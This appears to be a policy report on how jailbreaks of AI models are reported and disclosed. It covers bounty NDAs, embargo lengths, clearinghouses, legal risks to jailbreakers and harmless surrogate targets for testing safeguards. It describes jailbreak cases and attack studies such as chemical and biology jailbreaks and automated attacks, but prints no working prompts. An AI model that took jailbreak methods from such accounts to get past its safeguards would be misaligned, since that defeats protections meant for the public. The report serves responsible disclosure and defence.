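Anthropic says that in June the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This assessment is reassuring about Fable 5 in general, but it doesn't rate Amazon's jailbreak, and it comes from Anthropic's own announcement.

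Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want similar ones for biology and other dangerous subjects. They suggest that developers publish their criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. A finder who disagreed with a rating could appeal to an independent expert. The developer's leaders could overrule the expert, but they would have to sign off personally, and the developer would include the case in its published statistics. The developer would still make the final decision, but outsiders could see if it habitually underrated jailbreaks.

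### What researchers say is wrong with reporting

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that people who find dangerous jailbreaks often have nowhere suitable to report them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to do so. For jailbreaks that help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, finders had to be accepted into one of the two companies' bounty programs and sign an NDA.

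In Barton-Cooper's and Gleave's experience, the way to get a developer's attention is to know someone on the right team, which leaves out most people who might stumble on a jailbreak. In the worst example, Barton-Cooper warned xAI about a chemical-weapon jailbreak and got only an automated reply, even though he had written to the address that the company's bounty rules give for problems with a model's behavior.

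Their claim that there is no safe route outside the bounties is slightly too strong. Anthropic's public bounty rules give an email address that anyone can use to report jailbreaks. But an address is useful only if somebody reads the messages, as the xAI case shows. Many researchers also don't know which routes exist, though that would be easy to fix. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted people who look for AI flaws, and many had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels.

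Good connections with developers help, but they don't ensure that a reported flaw gets fixed. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for several developers, yet Gleave says companies dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

The NDAs are the most contested part of the bounties. Anthropic's program forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. If a jailbreak works on both companies' models, neither agreement clearly lets the person who found it tell the other company. Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's first bounty, sees no reason for anyone to accept such a contract just to tell a company about its own faults, especially when they may not be paid.

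Hidden criteria make an NDA harder to accept. Someone could work for weeks, sign away the right to publish, and then learn that the company doesn't think the result qualifies. Under OpenAI's terms, the NDA would still cover the rejected work. Users of the forum Hacker News raised this objection to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty. One said the work fit their interests well but signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask".

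Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that jailbreakers must either keep their findings secret indefinitely or post them on X, and that both choices are bad. They make a good case that NDAs deter some people, but forum comments can't show how many. Nobody has counted the jailbreaks that people kept secret or published because of an NDA, or compared similar bounties with and without one.

### Why developers want secrecy

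Developers want jailbreaks kept secret mainly so that they have time to fix them before criminals learn of them. In the rules of its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing, to prevent harm to its customers and others. It also asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission.

Some material also stays dangerous after the fix, including weapons instructions and prompts that people could combine into new jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let NDAs cover harmful answers and complete prompts.

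Neither reason explains why a participant can't say, a year later, that a jailbreak existed and the company fixed it. That information would help customers and governments compare developers and would hardly help an attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want participants to be able to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a reasonable time has passed. They also want exceptions that let participants inform governments and other affected developers.

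Developers may also have less admirable motives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a company may avoid documenting risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, then retreated after public backlash. The testimony shows that OpenAI was thinking about liability, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak report because of it. Ignoring a detailed warning could also count against a company in court.

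Google leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty for a different reason. It says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it directs users to the reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they received no acknowledgment and could not track the report. Another form, for illegal content, carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Neither had a place to describe how a jailbreak worked.

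They also dispute that the fixes must take so long, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Amazon case partly supports each side. Anthropic had a working fix within 18 days of the government's order, but the new classifier's extra false alarms will need further work. Google's reason is a fair argument against paying for each jailbreak as a separate bug, but a poor one against having an inbox for reports of dangerous ones.

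### Anthropic's channel without an NDA

Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 has much looser terms than its biology bounty. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay finders. They may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they are explicitly free to tell other affected companies.

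Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic announced the cyber program while recovering from the Fable 5 shutdown and badly needed to look responsible. That is probably part of the explanation, and another part may be that publication does more good in computer security. Users who know about a flaw in a program can protect themselves, and Anthropic endorses the security community's view that responsible publication helps defenders more than attackers. Publishing a way to get weapons advice from a chatbot doesn't help the public defend itself in the same way. This justifies stricter rules for biology, but not a rule that might stop someone who finds a jailbreak from warning a second developer.

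Under the cyber program, a finder could still wait a long time if Anthropic were slow to agree on a date. Anthropic is itself the finder when it uses Claude to look for flaws in open-source software. According to its progress page (Anthropic, 2026), it notifies the software's maintainers privately, gives them time for a fix, and then publishes the details on the timelines in its own disclosure policy. It could offer people who jailbreak Claude the same terms.

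Anthropic may be moving in that direction. It advertised for a *Head of Vulnerability Disclosure & Security Community* to run the jailbreak program, with authority to set the company's disclosure policy and timelines. The program's findings feed into decisions about releasing models. The advertised salary was $330,000 to $395,000, so Anthropic apparently takes the program seriously, even though it doesn't pay the people who supply the jailbreaks.

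### Publish at once, after an embargo, or never

A finder can publish immediately, report privately and publish after an embargo, or never publish. The table compares these rules on three points.

| | Publish at once | Publish after an embargo | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fix | Attackers can use the jailbreak until the fix is ready | The developer has a head start and a deadline | The developer has little outside pressure to hurry |
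| Several developers affected | They all find out, and so do attackers | Someone has to warn them all and set a common date | Some may never find out |
| Severity | Reasonable for minor jailbreaks | Reasonable for most harmful ones | Reasonable for prompts and answers that could help cause mass deaths |

Software offers some guidance on how long an embargo should be. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), researchers often give vendors 90 days before publishing. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys software flaws, allows 120. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI's effects on vulnerability research, examined 1,417 of the Initiative's advisories and found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. It rose to 148 days in the most recent quarter, based on only 28 cases. Chrome's median was much shorter, at 36 to 45 days in 2026, and 16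 to 26 days for reports that credited an AI system with finding the flaw.

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can probably fix a jailbreak faster than most software companies can fix a bug. Anthropic's 18 days came under extreme government pressure, so they are closer to a best case than a typical one. Still, 90 days looks generous for blocking a single technique. Stopping every variation might take years or never happen. An embargo should therefore end on an agreed date, not "when it is fixed", because "fixed" could mean anything between the two.

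The one real advantage of publishing at once is that the developer can't ignore the jailbreak. Whether this outweighs the harm depends largely on how easily other people could find the same jailbreak. Suppose 50 criminals would copy a posted jailbreak, and the embarrassment makes the developer fix it in 18 days. The criminals would have 900 days of use between them (50 × 18). Now suppose the finder reports it privately and the developer does nothing for a year. Private reporting would be worse only if at least three criminals discovered the jailbreak by themselves and used it all year (3 × 365 = 1,095).

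These numbers are invented, but the comparison shows why simple and difficult jailbreaks call for different rules. Keeping a simple pretext secret protects almost nobody, whereas few criminals could independently find a jailbreak that takes an expert many hours. Once a difficult jailbreak is published, criminals can use it immediately, while they often still need a working exploit to use a published software flaw.

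Embargoes are harder to manage when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. If five developers each have a 90% chance of fixing it within the embargo, and their chances are independent, the chance that all five finish in time is only 59% (0.9⁵). A finder who waited for the slowest developer might wait indefinitely, since without a firm date that developer would have little reason to hurry. But publishing on schedule would expose the customers of any developer that hadn't finished.

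At present, the person who finds a jailbreak usually also has to coordinate the reports. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone whose finding affects several AI services to report it to each one separately. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that filling in the forms for a dozen organizations could take a day or more. A hobbyist might reasonably prefer to publish the jailbreak in a single post on X.

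An embargo may achieve little for an open-weight model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that nobody can patch such a model centrally, because people already have their own copies. But if the method also works on a company's protected model, publishing it as a finding about the open model would still give it to attackers.

National law may also limit the choice. China requires companies to report flaws in network products to a ministry within two days. It forbids researchers to publish details of a flaw before a fix is available, or to share them with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. These rules may not cover jailbreaks. If they did, a Chinese hobbyist could tell Anthropic about a jailbreak of Claude but could not tell an American coordinator. The hobbyist could also never publish a jailbreak that the developer never fixed.

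Severity matters most in deciding how much detail to release. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from an industry group that tests AI systems, recommends asking whether a publication merely documents a weakness or makes it substantially easier to exploit. Researchers can publish success rates, the versions they tested, broad types of attack and cleaned-up examples without giving away a working method. The public can learn that a jailbreak exists long before it is safe to publish the prompt, if it ever is.

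For most harmful jailbreaks, the best default is a private report followed by publication on a fixed date. A finder can immediately publish an obviously minor jailbreak, such as a trick that makes a model swear. The prompt and answers from a universal biology jailbreak should stay permanently private, but after the embargo the finder should be free to say that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the fix took. If the developer never answers a report of a jailbreak this dangerous, the finder should go to a government or an independent coordinator before saying anything in public.

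People who find jailbreaks will sometimes misjudge how severe they are. A hobbyist with no training in biology can't easily tell whether an alarming answer is correct, and may dismiss one that would worry an expert. When in doubt, it is safer to report privately first, because a few weeks' delay does little harm and nobody can retract a prompt after posting it.

### A clearinghouse for AI flaws

Many of these difficulties would be smaller if finders could send one report to an independent organization that dealt with all the developers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and many others, proposed such an organization, a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them. The paper also proposed a standard report form and legal protection for people who test in good faith, according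 to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). Appel's main argument for a shared center was that a flaw in one system often appears in others with similar data or designs.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a more specific plan for jailbreaks, a clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, check who the finders were, and grade each jailbreak against criteria developed with all the leading companies. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time and set an embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish and pay a bounty from a fund supported by the developers. It would also publish figures on how often each model was jailbroken, how badly, and how long the fixes took.

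An outside coordinator would grade jailbreaks instead of the company whose model had failed, although developers would still pay the bounties and help write the criteria. People who found jailbreaks could also appeal to the coordinator when a company didn't reply. There is a precedent in software, where CERT/CC has played a similar role for decades.

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and Zhu's team released in July 2026, provides one part of such a system. The team first compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and found little consistency. OpenAI's form on the bounty site Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the security organization MITRE's had 53. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organizations.

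Longpre and colleagues then consulted 49 people from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Red teamers tried out early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had already found. They wanted a short form, while the organizations that receive reports wanted enough detail to sort and reproduce the flaws. FLARE-AI therefore requires only six answers and shows up to 24 further questions when relevant. It accepts any kind of flaw, so finders don't have to know whether a jailbreak counts as a "vulnerability". Finders can remain anonymous, and they get a standard report they can download or send to several organizations at once.

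One of those organizations is CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* says that CERT/CC's specialists will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. They can also issue a public notice and a CVE number, the standard label for a known software flaw. This should work well for a specific product flaw but may work less well for a jailbreak that people can keep rewording, since it would be hard to say when two prompts deserved the same number.

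FLARE-AI is still far from the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that at its launch it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. It doesn't pay finders, grade jailbreaks or set deadlines, and no developer has to act on the reports. Better forms would not have helped Barton-Cooper with xAI if nobody there was going to read his report.

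Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for AI developers to share serious risks and fixes with one another, as software companies do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They want the forum to publish how much the companies use it. The agreement wouldn't help customers of a developer that hadn't joined.

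A central clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many of the world's strongest models, often before anyone had fixed them, so it would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. It could reduce this risk by deleting prompts once developers had received them, but then it couldn't easily retest later models. Checking finders' identities would help keep out criminals who wanted to learn what others had found. It might also deter people like Pliny, who works under a pseudonym, unless the clearinghouse accepted anonymous reports and checked identities only when people asked to see others' reports.

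Developers may worry most about the plan to notify governments at the same time as companies. After June 2026, they have reason to fear that an official who hears about a jailbreak will shut down the model before anyone knows how serious it is. But they may not be able to keep governments out of the reporting process. Anthropic has already promised to notify US officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that an executive order set up in June. If each report included an independent grader's severity rating, officials would have a better basis for action than a description of what the model had done.

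## Can a jailbreaker be banned, sued or prosecuted?

A hobbyist who jailbreaks a model through their own account breaks the developer's terms of service. Developers can and do close accounts for this. They could also sue for breach of contract, and a prosecutor could try to bring charges under a computer crime law. A lawsuit or prosecution looks unlikely for someone who only types prompts, but the law is unsettled. Companies and governments wrote most of their protections for people who find security flaws, so these may not cover jailbreakers.

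### Losing the account

OpenAI banned Pliny the Liberator in April 2025 and later reinstated him. The company could have acted much sooner, since the press had covered his jailbreak of GPT-4o almost a year earlier. It didn't need a court's permission to close or reopen the account, so a ban is the easiest punishment to impose and undo. Pliny could complain to a large audience, but a hobbyist without one would have to rely on the company's appeals process, if it had one.

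Longpre and colleagues compared seven AI companies in early 2024 and found that only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for enforcement decisions. Longpre and colleagues also knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often, but they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They describe only one case, in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist without warning or explanation. The artist had shown that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Unrefunded subscriptions soon add up to hundreds of dollars, and a banned user can't simply open another account if the company also blocks their credit card and email address.

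These are anecdotes, partly from the researchers' own experience, so they don't show how common bans are. Longpre and colleagues say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. A developer could hardly ban all the many ordinary users who try to get around refusals, so a casual attempt is very unlikely to get someone banned. The risk is higher for people who jailbreak constantly or publish the results.

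The risk of a ban can still change what people test. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers waited to see whether others got into trouble before starting, or chose less sensitive subjects. Many preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack without an account.

### Being sued

A developer's easiest claim against a hobbyist would be breach of contract, but it would have to prove a financial loss to recover much money. A few forbidden answers seen by one person cause almost no loss. A lawsuit could also provoke a backlash, as Sony found when it sued George Hotz over the PlayStation 3.

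The best-known lawsuits over misuse of AI models involve much more than prompting. Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 concerns stolen credentials and the sale of access. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI service for doctors, sued three commercial rivals in 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence accused one of them, Pathway Medical, of stealing credentials, impersonating a medical provider in Florida and using dozens of prompts to make the model reveal how it worked. OpenEvidence called this "prompt injection", but the prompts were closer to jailbreaks because the users wrote them themselves.

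OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) also accuses Pathway of computer fraud, breach of contract and violating digital copyright law. A ruling could have shown whether a prompt alone can break any of these laws, but OpenEvidence dropped the suit that October after Doximity, another of the rivals, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that it settled with the third company, Veracity Health. According to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025), the Doximity case was still unresolved in late November 2025, when two rivals accused OpenEvidence of using the courts for "deceit, harassment and defamation".

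OpenAI has also described prompting as hacking in court, while defending itself against a copyright lawsuit from the *New York Times*, which had tested ChatGPT to gather evidence. Defending against a lawsuit is very different from suing a hobbyist, but the case suggests that a developer might make the same argument against anyone whose findings threatened it.

None of these cases was against a hobbyist who had only prompted a model through their own account. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a company can frighten someone with a private letter without suing.

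### What the American hacking law covers

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the authorization they have. Victims can sue under it as well as report the crime, though they usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. If breaking a website's terms of service counted as exceeding authorization, almost every jailbreaker could be prosecuted.

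The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had used his own login to look up a license plate in a police database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. People exceed it when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, not when they misuse information they are entitled to obtain.

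A hobbyist with an ordinary account is in a similar position to Van Buren. The developer lets them send prompts to the model, and they send prompts that the developer's rules forbid. On this reading the gate is up, so their access is authorized even if the prompt is dishonest. But the court did not decide whether a gate has to be technical or can be a contract term. A prosecutor might also argue that a classifier is a gate and that the answers it blocks are off limits. This argument would be much stronger against someone whose jailbreak exposed another customer's files than against someone who got a model to write a violent story.

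A ban makes the hobbyist's legal position worse. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company broke the CFAA when it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A banned jailbreaker who returns under a new name might face the same accusation.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had stopped Perplexity's AI agent from shopping on Amazon for its users. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). This was the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents and the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court considered only whether Amazon was likely to win, but if other courts adopt its reasoning,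 a hobbyist who jailbreaks an agent and sends it into somebody else's website may be personally responsible for the intrusion.

Someone who only prompts a model is probably less likely to be prosecuted than banned or sued. Account suspensions are the only reprisals Longpre and colleagues describe against people testing AI models, and their examples of people who faced legal trouble under the CFAA come from older security research. However, their paper dates from March 2024, and a minor criminal case could easily go unnoticed.

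Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain material, especially images, can itself be a crime, even for a tester. A developer's permission would not make a criminal request legal.

### The Justice Department's promise and its limits

In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It also said it would not bring charges merely because someone had broken a website's terms, for example by embellishing a dating profile. The policy on website terms may help hobbyists more, because it doesn't depend on their motives. The research policy covers only testing done "solely" in good faith, which would probably exclude people who jailbreak for fun.

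Both parts guide federal prosecutors, so they don't stop a company from suing or a state from bringing charges under its own law. A later administration could also withdraw them.

The research policy has another gap, because it covers only security flaws. A pupil who gets a school's tutoring chatbot to reveal other pupils' grades has clearly found a security flaw. If the pupil gets it to produce racist insults instead, the school would want to know, but nobody has broken into anything or taken any data. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists discrimination, toxicity, inaccuracy and fake intimate images among the problems that existing protections may not cover. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026), Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says the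 department's policy has helped security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

Jailbreaks that produce malware or weapons instructions fall somewhere in between. Someone who finds one could plausibly call it a security flaw, but might have to convince a prosecutor of that afterward.

### The 2024 copyright decision

Researchers also worried about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exceptions, such as the one that allowed phone jailbreaking in 2010.

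For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss requested an exception for research into bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and the company OpenPolicy wanted it to cover other harmful outputs, and a group of academic researchers supported them. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of such research. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* notes that the government's telecommunications agency also disagreed with the eventual decision.

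The opponents were a trade association for app makers, the organizations behind DVD and Blu-ray copy protection, and a coalition of creative industries. They considered the proposal far too broad, and the DVD and Blu-ray group feared it would cover disc players with AI features. They also argued that the researchers' real obstacle was the companies' terms of service.

The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, agreed with them on that last point and recommended against the exception. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) examines the three barriers that researchers said they had to get past:

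- **Accounts.** A researcher who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with valid credentials. Most of the district courts that had considered the question did not regard this as bypassing a login system. Breaking into the login system would be different.
- **Rate limits.** These cap how often someone can send requests. They don't require a password or anything similar, and a user can stay within them by slowing down.
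- **Safeguards.** An access control has to require some information or process before it lets a person in, and safeguards let through a nearly infinite variety of prompts without any. There was also no evidence that a model processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other.

Perlmutter therefore concluded that section 1201 did not seem to prohibit the research. Even if it did, she thought the research would probably be fair use of the software. But an exception would not help, because a company could still close a researcher's account. The Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

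The decision was better for jailbreakers than it sounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's analysis, co-written by Harley Geiger, who had argued for the exception, says researchers may now have grounds to dismiss threats under section 1201 as bogus. But the decision rested on limited evidence about models that companies run on their own servers, and Perlmutter made clear that she wasn't approving of the conduct. OpenEvidence still brought a DMCA claim against Pathway four months later.

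The Copyright Office has grouped the requests for the next round, now under way, into ten classes, and supporters' first comments are due on December 7, 2026, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). To do better than in 2024, AI researchers would have to show that section 1201 itself hinders their research.

### The UK and the EU

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly access a program or data without authorization, even if nothing is damaged or stolen. The maximum sentence for this basic offense is two years in prison. Parliament included no defense for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a defense for people who find and report vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards.

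A jailbreaker with their own account has permission to use the model, so a British prosecutor would have to argue that the permission didn't cover forbidden answers. There is some precedent for reading permission narrowly. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that an American Express employee's access to customer accounts not assigned to her could be unauthorized, even though the company's system let her open any account. The case against her was stronger than one against a jailbreaker would be, however, because she opened customer records she wasn't supposed to see, while a jailbreaker gets a rude or dangerous answer to their own prompt.

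EU law is more reassuring for hobbyists. A 2013 directive requires member states to punish intentional, unauthorized access to a computer system if the person got past a security measure and the case isn't minor. Its preamble says that breaking terms of service alone should not be grounds for prosecution. But a preamble only guides how courts interpret a law, national rules differ, and a court might treat a classifier as a security measure.

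Belgium went further in 2023 by protecting people who look for security flaws without permission, as long as they do only what is necessary and report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity center. That could be a good model for AI, but like the American policy it covers vulnerabilities in computer systems, and a harmful answer from a model may not count as one. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to document their adversarial testing, but this requirement doesn't give outsiders permission to test the models.

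### A safe harbor for AI research

Because the law leaves so much to companies, Longpre and colleagues propose that AI developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any conflicting terms of service. Under a technical safe harbor, which protects researchers' accounts, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate anyone it suspended by mistake.

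In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the company had included;
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or harming other users;
- stop if they came across someone else's data, report it at once and delete their copies.

These duties would suit many hobbyists reasonably well, because none of them requires a degree or an employer. Some would find it hardest to report a jailbreak and then wait three months before posting it.

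Longpre and colleagues found that existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This weakens the protection considerably, because the research has embarrassed the company that is judging it.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 supporting a safe harbor for third-party AI research, but companies have adopted only parts of the proposal. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, report that OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on "model issues" and some academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Cohere permits adversarial attacks on its models if researchers disclose what they find, but makes no explicit legal promise. Anthropic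 began paying for universal jailbreaks. Klyman and colleagues still found no major developer offering researchers comprehensive protection, and they want governments to require it if companies won't act. In June 2026, OpenAI still invited reports only of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" on its main disclosure page.

### HackerOne's version

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. The table compares it with the Justice Department's policy and the proposal by Longpre and colleagues.

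| | Justice Department, 2022 | Longpre and colleagues, 2024 | HackerOne, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Federal prosecutors | Any developer that agrees | Customers that opt in, for their own systems |
| What it covers | Security flaws | Any unwanted behavior | Flaws, vulnerabilities and "unintended" outcomes |
| Purpose of the testing | "Solely" good-faith research | "Solely" good-faith research | Good-faith research, without "solely" |
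| Lawsuits | Not covered | No lawsuits | No lawsuits |
| Account bans | Not covered | Appeal and reinstatement | Limited exemption from terms of service |

Because HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* omits the word "solely", a hobbyist who enjoys jailbreaking and also wants to report a flaw could count as acting in good faith. They would still have to avoid harming anyone and use what they learned mainly to improve safety. The promise covers only research that they report to the company while its program is active, so a hobbyist who simply posts a jailbreak on X would get no protection. Demanding payment before handing over a finding, or using the model to build a competing product, may count as bad faith.

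The statement's protection against bans is vague. A company that adopts the statement exempts good-faith research from terms that would interfere with it, but doesn't explicitly promise to keep the researcher's account open or to offer an appeal.

HackerOne's guidance says that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and should not withdraw protection afterward. If the two sides disagree, the guidance says they should look to best practice. These principles are sensible, but the short statement that companies adopt does not include them. Adopting the statement also doesn't change a program's scope, so a company could display the badge while keeping its most important model out of scope.

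HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research is on by default in new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. The announcement of the AI safe harbor lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but doesn't name any company that had adopted it.

### Would a safe harbor protect abusers?

Developers have good reason to worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Criminals already tell models that they have permission to attack a system, and they would presumably say the same to a company about to close their account.

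Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, not who they claimed to be. Suppose two people get a model to write working malware and both call it research. One reports the jailbreak the next day and deletes the code, while the other uses it to break into a clinic. Only the first would have followed the rules, and the developer could still sue the second and help the police.

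This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because a court can look at the evidence afterward. It works less well for account bans. A developer often has to decide while someone is still using the model, before it knows whether they will report anything, and it can't take back a dangerous answer. Klyman and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell researchers from abusers, and suggest that outside reviewers approve some people in advance and check disputed suspensions.

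Longpre and colleagues would have universities, nonprofits or government bodies approve testers in advance. Each institution would get its own access keys and take responsibility for any misuse by the people it approved. That would deter most impostors, but a hobbyist without an institution might find nobody willing to vouch for them. An appeal after a suspension would suit hobbyists better. The developer could suspend a suspicious account immediately and restore it once the user had shown what they were doing and reported the jailbreak.

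Under a technical safe harbor, the developer could also keep its refusal training and classifiers in place for everyone, so an abuser posing as a researcher would still have to get past them. The abuser would keep the account longer, which matters most in biology, where a single answer could do lasting harm. For ordinary jailbreaks, the extra risk is probably small, since a banned criminal can often open another account or use a stolen one.

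## What would a program built for hobbyists look like?

A safe harbor would stop a developer from punishing hobbyists who follow its rules, but it would give them nowhere to practice and little reason to report what they find. A program for them would also need harmless targets that anyone may attack, staff who reply to reports, and a way for good testers to earn wider access and pay. No developer in the earlier comparison offers all of this, so the design below combines published proposals with inferences from the evidence so far.

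### Harmless targets

To show that a safeguard fails, a jailbreaker usually has to extract either something dangerous, such as weapons instructions, or something trivial, such as swearing. The first is sometimes illegal, and the second proves very little. A surrogate goal avoids both problems. The developer picks a harmless subject, forbids the model to discuss it, and defends the ban with the same methods it uses for dangerous subjects.

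Suppose the developer chooses beekeeping as a harmless test topic. It trains a practice model to refuse questions about bees, trains a classifier to block answers about hives, and invites everyone to try to get instructions for harvesting honey. Anyone who succeeds has beaten a realistic safeguard without obtaining dangerous information.

Researchers already use this idea to study jailbreaks. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse math and biology questions whose answers could be checked automatically. Instructing Llama 3.1 70B not to answer math questions was enough to make it refuse 99.6% of them. The researchers then tried eight known jailbreaks. Some left the model nearly as capable as before, while others got it to answer but reduced its accuracy by up to 92%.

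Nikolić and colleagues call this loss the jailbreak tax, which is the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right but gets 45% right when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. A developer could use the same method to judge a reported jailbreak without asking a weapons expert to read the output. It would put the harmless subject into the reported prompt and check the answers against a key. But the developer should not expect the tax to protect anyone, because the tax was less than 1% for the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search of GPT-5.6 Sol.

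A surrogate goal is useful only if it is about as hard to reach as a real one. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) used a very simple goal, which was to make three small models write the forbidden word "purple". With the better of two training methods, the models avoided the word on every ordinary test question, but automated attacks made them write it more than 96% of the time. A filter that rejected any answer containing "purple" did work. A developer could therefore win a contest about one word with a filter and learn almost nothing about preventing weapons advice, which can't be identified by a single word.

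Beekeeping is a better target than "purple" because people can describe it in many ways. A developer could still cheat by protecting information about beekeeping more strictly than information about pathogens. An outside organization could make this harder by choosing the subject and changing it every few months.

The developer's staff would also have to try each winning technique on the real safeguards. If 40 of 50 techniques that unlock beekeeping also get past the biology classifier, the practice model is a good substitute, but if only two do, the hobbyists are finding few weaknesses in the real safeguards. A high transfer rate also creates a risk, because a published beekeeping jailbreak may work for biology once someone changes the subject. The program could therefore post scores immediately but hold back methods until staff have tested them, and apply the disclosure rules for serious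 jailbreaks to any that transfer.

### Three models for a safety bounty

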